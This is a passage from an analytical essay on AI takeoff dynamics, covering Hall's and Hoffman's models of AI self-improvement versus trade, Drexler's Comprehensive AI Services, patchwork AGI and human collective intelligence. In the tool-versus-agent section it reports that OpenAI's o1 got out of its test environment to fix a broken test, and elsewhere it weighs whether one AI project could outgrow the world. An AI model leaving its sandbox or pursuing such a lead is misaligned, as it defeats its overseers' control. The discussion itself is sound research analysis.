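J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, reached a conclusion like Hanson's by asking what a single human-level AI should do with its time. His calculation appears in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009) and comes from a paper he gave at the AGI-08 conference.

Hall starts with the people who were already improving AI. He counts about 1 per cent of the US population as scientists and engineers, and about 1 per cent of those as working in fields related to cognitive science, which gives 30,000 people. He assumes that together they improve AI as fast as Moore's law improves chips. Hall doesn't give the rate, but his figures imply about 0.6 a year. Each researcher therefore contributes about 0.00002 a year (0.6/30,000).

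An AI as good as one researcher would improve itself by the same 0.002 per cent a year and take about 35,000 years to double its ability. If it instead worked as an accountant and spent its salary on new hardware, it could improve at about the pace of the whole computer industry. Hall notes that his conclusion hardly depends on his estimate of the number of researchers. If 300 researchers could produce all the progress, the AI would still improve itself by only 0.2 per cent a year.

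The AI could in principle keep trading until it was as productive as the whole field and then work alone, but Hall argues that it would never become that productive, because everyone else would be using AI too. An AI that gets better at designing chips is still better off buying them from Intel, since Intel is also getting better. An AI that was an expert in hardware should design hardware for the market and buy its software from others.

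In Hall's second case, all 30,000 researchers build AIs that can each do one researcher's job, then resign so that their salaries can be spent on renting servers to run 30,000 copies. The same money buys more computing every year, which adds 0.6 to the annual growth rate. Hall assumes that the AIs' improvements to their own software add another 0.6. At a continuously compounded rate of 1.2, the AIs' capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and after ten years the 30,000 AIs are equivalent to about 5 billion people.

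Hall calls this an upper limit, since most technologies level off and the slowest-improving component holds back the rest. It also depends heavily on his version of Moore's law. If hardware and software each doubled every 18 months, growth would be 2.5-fold a year and the total after ten years would be about 310 million. Even that would be a very fast takeoff by ordinary economic standards. But a whole research field produces this growth, and half of it comes from cheaper computing that the AIs buy from other people.

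Hall's calculation is a much stronger argument against one AI outrunning the world than against one project doing so. A company that ran 30,000 copies of a human-level researcher would match his estimate of the size of the whole field, and the fictional company in *AI 2027* runs 200,000. The argument about Intel also assumes that everyone gets comparable AI at about the same time. If the leading company kept its best researcher model for internal use, the rest of the market would not speed up with it. Hall expected sharing because he thought that if programming proved easy for AI, developers would turn the ability into tools for human programmers. They have done so, and Epoch AI reports that demand for coding models grew explosively in 2026, but a developer can sell one model and still keep a better one for itself.

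### Hoffman's model: how much to trade

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* starts from Bostrom's equation for the speed of improvement and lets the AI choose between improving its own algorithms and earning money to buy hardware. Hoffman works out how a project should divide its time between the two.

Let S be the quality of the project's software and H the amount of its hardware. Its intelligence, I, rises with

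S^α × H^β

Here α and β have different meanings from those in the previous section. If software improves by 1 per cent, S^α × H^β rises by about α per cent, and β does the same for hardware. The project puts a share A of its effort into algorithms and the rest into earning money:

dS/dt = b × I × A

dH/dt = c × I × (1 − A)

The constants b and c measure how much software or hardware the project gets for each unit of effort. A project that is short of hardware should first earn money, and one that is short of good algorithms should first do research. Eventually another unit of effort adds the same amount to intelligence whichever way the project uses it. To keep that balance, software and hardware must grow at the same percentage rate, which happens when

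A = α/(α + β)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the project should put 30 per cent of its effort into its own algorithms and 70 per cent into earning money. The best split doesn't depend on b or c, so it is the same whatever the price of hardware. Hoffman shows that it also stays the same if hardware prices fall steadily or the AI's work becomes steadily more valuable.

Because α and β add up to 1 here, the project grows exponentially. Its long-run growth rate is proportional to A^0.3 × (1 − A)^0.7, so a project that turns inwards grows much more slowly.

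| Share of effort on own algorithms | Growth rate compared with the best possible |
|---|---|
| 10% | 86% |
| 30% | 100% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 100% | falls towards zero |

So far this supports Hall, though the result assumes that a project can buy hardware but not algorithms. Suppose it could license algorithms from others, and effort spent earning the fees improved its software ten times as much as the same effort spent on its own research. It would still put 30 per cent of its effort into software, but would use all of it to earn licence fees rather than to do research for its own use. Its growth rate would rise by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two. Every other project could buy the same licences, so none would have a lasting lead in software. Hoffman concludes that a single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, because anyone could then assemble a leading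 AI whenever it was profitable.

If projects keep their algorithms secret, the leader can be well ahead of the next project while still spending 70 per cent of its effort on trade. Hanson's argument tends to treat trading and sharing innovations as the same thing, because in his picture a team earns money by letting others use its innovations. But an AI company can sell a model's answers without revealing how it trained the model, although rivals can recover some of the model's ability by training their own models on those answers, which is called distillation.

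The answer changes again if investors pay for hardware, because the AI can then spend less of its time earning money. With β at 0.7, once outside money supplies more than 70 per cent of the project's total resources, the AI should spend all its time on its own algorithms. (Hoffman gives the threshold as α/(α + β), which would be 30 per cent, but his assumptions imply β/(α + β). The two formulas agree in his example, where α equals β.) Hall's AI had to work as an accountant because nobody else was paying for its upgrades, whereas a company with tens of billions of dollars from investors can set its AI to research straight away.

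### Projects that are no longer small

Hanson most directly attacked the idea that an explosion could happen overnight. Early discussions considered this possibility, but few people now find it plausible, partly because experiments take time, according to the 80,000 Hours article *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The article's own scenario compresses three years of progress into one, which would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million.

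The leading projects are also far bigger than the one Hanson described. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. Those two, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half in total. If compute is a fair measure of effort, OpenAI would have needed to be six to nine times as productive per unit of compute as everyone else to match their combined output, while a tiny project would have needed to be thousands of times as productive.

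Compute is only a rough measure, and it could mislead in either direction. Much of the world's AI compute is used to recommend videos or answer customers' questions, so OpenAI's share of AI research may be larger than its share of chips. But chip design, power generation and university research also drive progress in AI, and OpenAI does little of that work. Still, the figures show that a local takeoff can't be dismissed on the grounds that a leading project is small.

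Hanson's point about dependence holds up better. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Five large technology companies owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and one of them, Google, competes with both. Such a company can't withdraw from the world economy and improve itself in private, because it needs other firms to keep selling to it, and they can raise their prices or reserve the chips for themselves.

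But they may not want to. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of one of its largest data centres, and part of another, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Hanson expects trade to spread gains, and xAI does get paid. But the deal also moved a large amount of compute from one frontier developer to another that was growing very fast. A leader that can outbid its rivals for chips can use trade to extend its lead, as Lifland suspected.

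### When trade favours the larger group

Increasing returns, which are central to Yudkowsky's case, can work against a leader that cuts itself off. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explains why, using countries as an example. If larger economies grow faster, the largest will pull away from the others if none of them trade. But countries that trade with each other grow as one larger economy, so a country with a quarter of world output would fall behind if the other three quarters traded among themselves.

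The steepest curve in the previous section, where α was 2, shows the size of the effect. If world output starts at 1 and the overall speed of growth is 1 per year, then after a year alone the country's output has grown from 0.25 to 0.33, while the rest of the world's has grown from 0.75 to 3. The country's share has dropped from 25 per cent to 10. If the country had started with 60 per cent, its share would have reached about 86 per cent after a year and a half. A leader can outgrow the rest of the world this way only if it starts with more than half of world output.

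Forethought thinks the US could come to produce more than half of world output, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A country with more than half could threaten to stop trading unless others accepted terms that protected its lead. The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that others would copy the leader's technology. AI makes thinking cheap, but it still needs factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and the new robots would then be in Germany, where other firms could take them apart and copy them. Preventing this would take a large government effort that would hurt American companies.

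Copying might become harder as AI takes over research. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to drop sharply then because rivals would have nobody to recruit, which is much the same reason Bostrom gives. The lack of recruits would do much less to stop rivals from copying robots and other physical products once the leader had sold them.

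A single company would find it easier than a country to control what it sells, because its managers can refuse a deal that would help a rival. But it would start much further behind. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital before another company caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so even a company that had already acquired $1 trillion would need about nine doublings to overtake it.

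Forethought supposes the company might have nine months, in which case its capital would have to double every month. Forethought estimates about one doubling a year just after AGI, though it later added that faster growth was more plausible if AI had already improved greatly through software alone. At one doubling a year, the company would have to keep its monopoly for about nine years, and governments would have strong security reasons to step in during that time.

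## The case that advanced AI will be many systems working together

Yudkowsky and Hanson argue about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, asks what the AI would look like, whoever builds it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that the most capable AI would more likely be a large collection of services than a single machine with plans of its own. A service, such as translating a document or designing a chip, is a task done for a person or another program, normally with a limited result, a limited budget and a deadline. Drexler called the full collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

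### AI research as a set of tasks

Drexler argues that if AI advances far enough to automate every task that people do, it will also automate AI research, because that research consists of such tasks. Researchers write training algorithms, build tests of ability, look for better network designs and design chips. These jobs depend on one another only loosely, and none needs a worker who can do everything, so developers can hand them to software one at a time. By 2017, programs were tuning the settings of neural networks, finding better network designs and discovering new rules for adjusting weights during training. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time.

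Drexler argues from the order of events that the automated researcher will be a collection of systems rather than a single agent, which the deduction alone doesn't show. An AI that could improve itself would have to be good at AI development, and its makers could use that skill immediately in their ordinary research, where they can test and replace each part separately. Packing the whole research process into one agent would be extra work, and he sees nothing to gain from it.

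### One turn of the loop

Architecture search, the automated search for better network designs, shows how AI can improve AI without any system rewriting itself. A company that wants a better translation service, for example, could use one system to search for a better design for the network that translates.

1. Engineers choose the building blocks that a network may contain, and a score that combines accuracy with speed.
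2. A search program proposes a design. Other software builds a network to that design, trains it and measures its score. The search program uses the score to choose its next proposal, and the cycle repeats many times.
3. Engineers add the best design to a library of parts. A training service uses it to build a new translator, a testing service looks for faults, and the company releases the translator as a fixed version.
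4. The search program is itself a neural network, so engineers also use the new design to build its successor, which finds good designs faster.

The old search program produced a part that engineers used to build its replacement, so it never changed itself. The translator doesn't change itself either, since it doesn't contain the software that trained it and stops learning once the company releases it. People learn and speak a language with the same brain, but AI developers can use separate systems for learning and performance.

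How much the loop speeds up research depends on how much of the work it automates. If network design takes 10 per cent of a project's time, a program that does it instantly makes the project only 1.11 times as fast. Automating half the work this way doubles the speed, and automating 99 per cent makes research a hundred times as fast. Drexler's gradual route could therefore still end in an intelligence explosion, with most of the acceleration coming late. One company could do all of this, or different companies could supply the search program, the chips and the training methods.

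### How a collection of services becomes general

Drexler's collection of AI services is general because one of its services develops new ones. Without that service, a set of specialised systems such as a translator and a chip designer would not amount to general intelligence. When a client describes a new task, the development service asks questions, assembles existing parts or trains a new system, tests the result and delivers it. Drexler therefore treats the "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

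He pictures all possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover it. Similar tasks lie close together, a broad service covers a large area, and a gap is a task that no service can do yet. The service that makes other services covers a very large area, but its clients have to wait while it works. Neural networks could help match each request to the right service, because they already represent similar words, images and products as similar lists of numbers.

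Drexler expects many specialised AI systems instead of one general system because much specialised knowledge comes in separate blocks. One person can learn organic chemistry while another learns financial management, and neither needs much of the other's knowledge at work. He also points to a 2017 translation system that passed fragments of each sentence to a few "experts", chosen from a pool of thousands of small networks. The experts started with the same design and specialised during training. This shows that dividing labour can help even within a task that looks indivisible. But the experts were parts of one network, so the example fits equally well with the view that advanced AI will be a single integrated system.

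### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. It was also a good starting point for specialised systems, because developers could train it further on a narrow field or just give it instructions that set its role.

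He made a larger concession about agents. In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services, because it would need all their abilities and would also have to integrate them. Language models showed how one system could have a very wide range of abilities, and he accepted that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that developers would probably build them. Language models lack goals of their own, but this did not reassure him, because a user can prompt one to act as an agent with dangerous goals.

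He kept his account of the feedback loop. By then, the most striking uses of AI in AI development involved language models helping to train other language models, for example by writing training examples or judging answers. This lets one model improve another without either having to rewrite itself.

Drexler sets out his current view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of 27 essays he wrote over two years. He describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct through organised work, much as a space agency does. Competing models would draft plans and criticise one another's drafts. People would choose among the plans with advice from AI, specialised systems would do limited jobs on fixed budgets, and other systems would check the results. He thinks AI development has moved in this direction, and cites a 2024 observation from Berkeley AI Research that the best results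 increasingly came from systems with several components.

Drexler accepts that developers may build unified agents, and argues only that very high capability doesn't require them. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to the essays, describes them as an attempt to show readers what people could build, which is not a straight prediction and not quite a recommendation. They therefore support a forecast less strongly than the 2019 report, in which he wanted the services model to have "substantial and arguably predominant weight" in thinking about AI strategy.

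### General ability in a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who cite Drexler as a forerunner, offer a more definite hypothesis, which they call patchwork AGI: general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. Drexler describes engineers assembling services on purpose, but Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a network that becomes general without anyone planning it.

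Suppose a homeowner asks an AI agent to file an insurance claim for a storm-damaged roof. The agent sends photographs to a second agent that assesses damage, the policy to a third that reads contracts, and a list of repairs to a fourth that estimates local building costs. None of them can tell from the photographs whether the beams are sound, so the first agent hires a roofer to inspect them. It then combines the findings and files a claim that no member of the group could have prepared alone.

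To be generally intelligent, a group would have to handle a very wide range of tasks, not just settle one kind of claim. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it included people like the roofer but they did only narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

A calculation shows why there might be no clear moment when such a network arrives. Suppose there are ten skills, each task needs four of them, and every combination of four is equally common. That makes 210 kinds of task. An agent with six of the skills can do 15 of them alone. If each new agent adds one missing skill, the number of kinds the network can do grows as follows.

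| Skills in the network | Share of tasks it can do |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7% |
| 7 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 60% |
| 10 | 100% |

Each new skill is worth more than the last because it combines with all the others, but there is no obvious point at which the network becomes general.

General ability could also arrive suddenly. Suppose there are ten skills, each kind of task needs four of them, and two agents with six skills each cover all ten between them. Working separately, the agents can do only 30 of the 210 kinds of task, or 14 per cent. They can do all 210 if someone adds an orchestrator, a program that splits up tasks and sends each part to the right agent. Tomašev and colleagues consider both the gradual and the sudden route possible. They think a network might even manage without an orchestrator if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack.

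The calculation assumes that handovers of work between agents never fail. If each handover succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a task with three handovers succeeds 86 per cent of the time, and a task with twenty only 36 per cent. A network therefore needs very reliable handovers, or good ways of catching mistakes, before it can do long jobs that a single agent can't.

Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of AI systems to grow mainly for economic reasons. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. Even if general models become much cheaper, specialised models may still cost slightly less, but finding one and handing over the work adds to the price. Suppose a job costs 10 cents with a general model and 4 cents with a specialised one, plus 2 cents for the handover. The specialised model is cheaper, at 6 cents in total. If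 both models become ten times cheaper and the handover still costs 2 cents, the general model is cheaper, at 1 cent against 2.4.

Handovers between agents take effort, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues emphasise shared protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which give agents standard ways to connect to tools and to one another. They think the network could grow faster than its safeguards if connecting agents becomes almost effortless, but will remain sparse if it stays difficult. They also note that electricity and computers took time to bring benefits, because firms first had to reorganise around them.

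They also expect a patchwork because single models have uneven skills and struggle with long tasks. When they wrote, most models could manage only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. That limit has since risen quickly. As single models improve, there is less need to combine them to cover gaps in their skills. A single model may still have to work with other systems for physical work, or for access to data and tools that somebody else controls.

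Tests that examine one model at a time could miss a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also propose market rules and oversight to keep these networks safe.

### Would one integrated system do better?

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AIs that can act will outcompete those that only give answers and leave the action to people. One reason is speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. Acting also helps an AI learn. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern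 adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as an AI that can't act. Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train, which this last argument leaves out.

These are good arguments against AI that never acts, but Drexler's services do act. He counts the planning and steering of a self-driving car as services, and he expects some services to be agents with limited jobs. He and Gwern draw on some of the same research in architecture search, but Gwern treats architecture search as an example of AI making choices about its own design, while Drexler treats it as one of many research services. Their disagreement is over whether planning, learning and acting need to happen in the same system.

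Drexler also responds to the point about speed, arguing that people can set the goals of basic research and monitor it from outside without approving every step. For products that affect the world, he thinks human guidance is part of what makes the service useful. This argument is less convincing where whoever decides fastest wins, as in trading or war.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Drexler's model allows for agents, but he expects a limited task to keep a system focused. The o1 case is a problem for that expectation, because o1 used a method its developers hadn't intended even though its task was limited.

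Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report on LessWrong, raised a different objection. He thinks modern AI has shown that training a whole system on the final result, known as end-to-end training, usually works better than designing the system in parts. For example, a speech translation system in three parts might turn speech into text, translate the text and read it aloud. The text doesn't record the speaker's tone, so the later parts can't use it. A system trained end to end can learn to keep whatever information improves the translation. Shah expects services to come first because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them one task at a time as computing power and data grow.

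Drexler replied to Shah by email that integrated agents seem more efficient only because of an "illusion of simplicity". He argued that an agent that could do both chemistry and finance would still need the knowledge and division of labour of two specialists, and that combining them in one agent would only hide them. He is right that the agent wouldn't be simple, but Shah's point was about performance, and a complicated system put together by training could still perform better than one put together by engineers.

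Language models have since given both views some support. A single general model now does many jobs that once had separate systems, as Shah's argument would suggest. But developers also surround these models with tools and give copies different roles, which is closer to what Drexler described. The two approaches can also be combined. A commenter on Shah's post imagined a translator, a text classifier and a spelling corrector that all use one language model and send their errors back to it, so that it improves for all of them. Shah broadly agreed, but he expected the shared model to become harder to understand as the systems using it grew more closely linked.

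In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo doubts that complex tasks divide so neatly into separate services. Combining services for a new task may take a broad understanding of the world. If so, the coordinating system would have to be nearly as general as the agent it was meant to make unnecessary. The same difficulty applies to the orchestrator in a patchwork AGI.

Even if services come first, they may not stay separate for long. In a comment on Shah's post, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't simply connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, then give the pair access to the internet. Shah thought the combined system's aims would depend on what the user asked for, unlike those of an agent trained as a whole towards one long-term goal, but he agreed that this difference didn't clearly solve any major problem. Drexler saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents,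 and thought people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

### Large tasks and large innovations

Drexler and Hanson both expect capability to be spread over many parts, but Hanson points out in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) that their arguments are about different things. Hanson argues that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that progress seldom comes in steps large enough to put one project far ahead. Drexler argues that tasks aren't lumpy, meaning that one system seldom gains much from doing a great many of them together.

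Either tasks or innovation could be lumpy without the other. If several companies each had one general model and improved it in small steps, so that none got far ahead, only tasks would be lumpy. If thousands of narrow services all depended on a single large discovery that one company kept secret, only innovation would be lumpy. Drexler would then be right about how AI is structured, even though Yudkowsky was right about who controlled it.

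Hanson compares AI services with firms to judge how large they will become. Most economists don't think unregulated firms would grow into the few giant companies that Marx and Engels expected. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise it does better to buy from someone else. Hanson suspects that Drexler's critics are overestimating the gains from size in the same way Marx and Engels did, and he expects AI systems of much wider scope to need much more internal structure.

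The comparison with firms supports the idea that large systems will have parts, but it is weaker evidence about how many jobs one model will do. A firm that enters a new line of business has to hire and manage more people, whereas a language model can often take on a new kind of job with only new instructions.

### Many systems, few owners

Drexler's model doesn't require different services to have different owners, and some of it suggests that ownership could become concentrated. Drexler thinks that developers gain a strong advantage by pooling experience from many copies of a system. A company with a million self-driving cars can collect as much driving experience in one day as a company with 10,000 cars collects in a hundred days, and it can spread the cost of development over a hundred times as many cars. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists economic concentration among the topics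 Drexler says little about, even though very large models may leave only a few companies able to compete.

A patchwork AGI could also depend on very few companies. Tomašev and colleagues note that its agents may all be copies of one base model, which would help them coordinate. The company that owned the model could then raise its price or withdraw it from the whole network.

The most valuable service for an owner to keep private would be the one that makes new services. Rivals could buy all the owner's other services and still take longer than the owner to build new ones.

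## What human progress shows about individual and collective intelligence

Both sides of the dispute use human history as evidence, because people are the only known case of general intelligence transforming a planet. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, and only the human line built cities. If better individual brains explain most of the difference, one AI with a better mind might outpace the rest of the world as humans outpaced chimpanzees. If the explanation is instead knowledge that many people accumulate and share, an AI that cut itself off from everyone else would lose much of what has made intelligence powerful.

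### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends the second explanation in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise his thesis in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*. He argues that people dominate many habitats because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools built up over generations, and not because individuals are especially clever.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain in which each person is a neuron. They point out that explorers with normal human brains have often failed to survive where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked the local know-how. They argue that new ideas come from luck, from combining existing ideas and from small improvements. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally let some touch a hot stove, but he already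 knew about the rubber industry's problems and recognised the value of the discovery. Darwin and Wallace, who independently arrived at natural selection, had both read Malthus and travelled among islands. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that these are only examples, and that nobody has checked a random sample of inventions.

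Brains still matter in their account, because they think brains and culture grew together. A larger brain could hold more knowledge about finding and cooking food, and the extra food supplied the energy the larger brain needed.

Henrich's mathematical model from 2004 shows why the number of people might matter. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. The average skill changes in each generation by

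−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *a* measures how far a typical copy falls short, *b* measures how much the learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of people who can learn from one another. A group needs at least 84 people to avoid losing the skill if *a* is five times *b*, and at least 616 if *a* is seven times *b*. Harder skills therefore need larger groups, but better copying can help far more than a larger population. Each extra person helps less as the group grows, so going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 adds no more than going from 100 to 200.

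### Apes and young children

If people owe their success to learning from others, small children should already be unusually good at it, even before they outdo apes at much else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each took the same 16 kinds of test over three to five hours. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as the experimenter moved it, and some concerned other minds, such as working out what the experimenter was trying to do.

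| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tests** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| **All social tests** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' attention and aims | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tests overall, and much worse at using a stick to reach a reward (23 per cent against 74). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans have more of every mental ability from an early age. But about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tests comes from learning from a demonstration, which the researchers tested with only three trials per participant.

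The ages also limit the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that later gain comes from teaching and how much from a brain that takes longer to mature. Herrmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children beat the apes at several tests of cause and effect, such as using a noise to find hidden food.

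### Bigger groups in the laboratory

Experiments on group size test Henrich's model more directly. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes one by Maxime Derex's team in which 366 male students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They watched a demonstration of how to make a tool, then spent 15 rounds drawing arrowheads or fishing nets on a computer, which scored each design by how much food it would catch. After every round they saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most began with tools worse than the demonstrated one. The groups of 8 and 16 ended with tools at least as good as it, but the groups of 16 did no better than the groups of 8. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports that small groups were also more likely to give up the harder, more rewarding tool for the simpler one.

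*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) disputes the result. It reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups did worse. But *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi) found a benefit from larger groups when 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles.

The clearest contrary result comes from *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), in which 543 students built paper planes in chains of eight generations, with each generation studying the planes of the one before. When each student saw one earlier plane, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres between the first generation and the last. With two planes, the gain was a statistically insignificant 0.22 metres, and with four, the last generation's planes flew slightly less far than the first's.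 People who each built eight planes alone improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the best chains, though they had far more practice.

The students in the larger groups had better planes to learn from, but copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to remember at once. In Derex's experiment, by contrast, participants could look up the best design and ignore the rest. A larger group probably helps only if its members can tell whom to learn from without studying everyone.

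### Did Tasmania lose its technology?

The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that Tasmanian technology slowly declined after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich built his model to explain this decline, and proposed that too few people remained in contact to maintain difficult skills. If he was right, isolation alone can make a society lose knowledge, which would be a warning for anyone planning to develop AI in isolation.

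Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that Tasmanian technology declined. Bone points are the only kind of object that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. They were easy to make, since people only had to break a long bone and rub the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians later still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make.

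Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model assumes people copy the best performer, whereas in small societies most people learn mainly from their parents. If everyone learned only from a parent, group size would make no difference. Henrich and colleagues reply that even a little learning from experts restores the effect, though more slowly. Aka foragers in central Africa learn most skills from their parents but learn elephant hunting from great hunters. This seems a good answer to the objection about the model, but Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper, adding that little in the theory depends on it.

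Comparisons across societies don't settle the matter either. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations, such as the risk of food running out. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six found no such effect. The positive results came from food-producing societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding groups. Henrich and colleagues object that studies should count how many people exchange knowledge, including with neighbouring groups, rather than use census figures. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures those exchanges.

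Specialisation could also explain the positive results. A larger society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get better through practice. Its tools would then improve because fewer people work on each skill, whereas Henrich's model predicts that a skill improves when more people work on it.

### Why specialisation deepens as knowledge grows

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that specialisation is usually limited by the cost of coordinating specialists, rather than by the size of the market as Adam Smith had thought. They also argued that specialisation can go further as knowledge grows.

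A simple version shows how the two forces interact. Suppose *n* people divide a job into *n* specialities. Each gains *H*√*n* from specialising, where *H* is the general knowledge available, and loses *cn* to meetings, misunderstandings and waiting for the others. Output per person is then

*H*√*n* − *cn*

which is highest when *n* = (*H*/2*c*)². If *c* is 1 and *H* is 8, the best team has 16 people. Doubling knowledge to 16 raises the best size to 64, and so does halving the cost of coordination. The square root is only an illustration, but the direction holds whenever more knowledge makes specialising more worthwhile. Real teams differ a great deal in how well they coordinate. Watts, Mao and Suri, in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, note that neither theory nor evidence consistently favours large teams for complex work.

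The economist Benjamin Jones gives a more concrete reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Every child starts knowing nothing, so the more humanity knows, the more a future inventor has to learn before adding to that knowledge. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field, and those who know a narrower field need more collaborators.

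Jones found both responses in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. His *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that the age at which people made their greatest discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century. With Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, he found that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

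Cheaper travel, larger instruments and pressure to publish could also have made teams bigger, but they don't explain as easily another of Jones's findings, that teams are larger in fields where an inventor has more earlier work to master. So the burden of knowledge is probably a cause of specialisation, even if it accounts for only part of the growth in teams.

### Better brains and a wasteful civilisation

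Yudkowsky thinks that better brains explain most of human progress. As rough evidence, he notes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection had apparently not run into sharply diminishing returns. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. It also assumes that the later gains came from brains, which the collective brain account disputes.

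His other argument concerns how badly people pool their intelligence. Eight billion people with some 86 billion neurons each have about 7 × 10^20 neurons between them, which makes humanity look almost impossible for one AI to match. Yudkowsky argues that civilisation wastes much of this capacity:

- **Slow speech.** People have to squeeze their thoughts into words. At 150 words a minute, reading a 100,000-word book aloud takes eleven hours.
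- **Years of schooling.** A scientist who trains until 25 and retires at 65 spends more than a third of those years preparing to work.
- **Duplicated learning.** If a thousand engineers each spend four years on the same material, society pays for 4,000 years of study to put one body of knowledge into a thousand heads.

A 1999 chess game illustrates how much ability can be lost when people pool their ideas by voting. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after hearing from four young experts. Kasparov won in 62 moves, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, but not as well as Kasparov alone. Voting is a crude way to combine ideas. Scientists do it much better because they can test one another's results and build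 on them.

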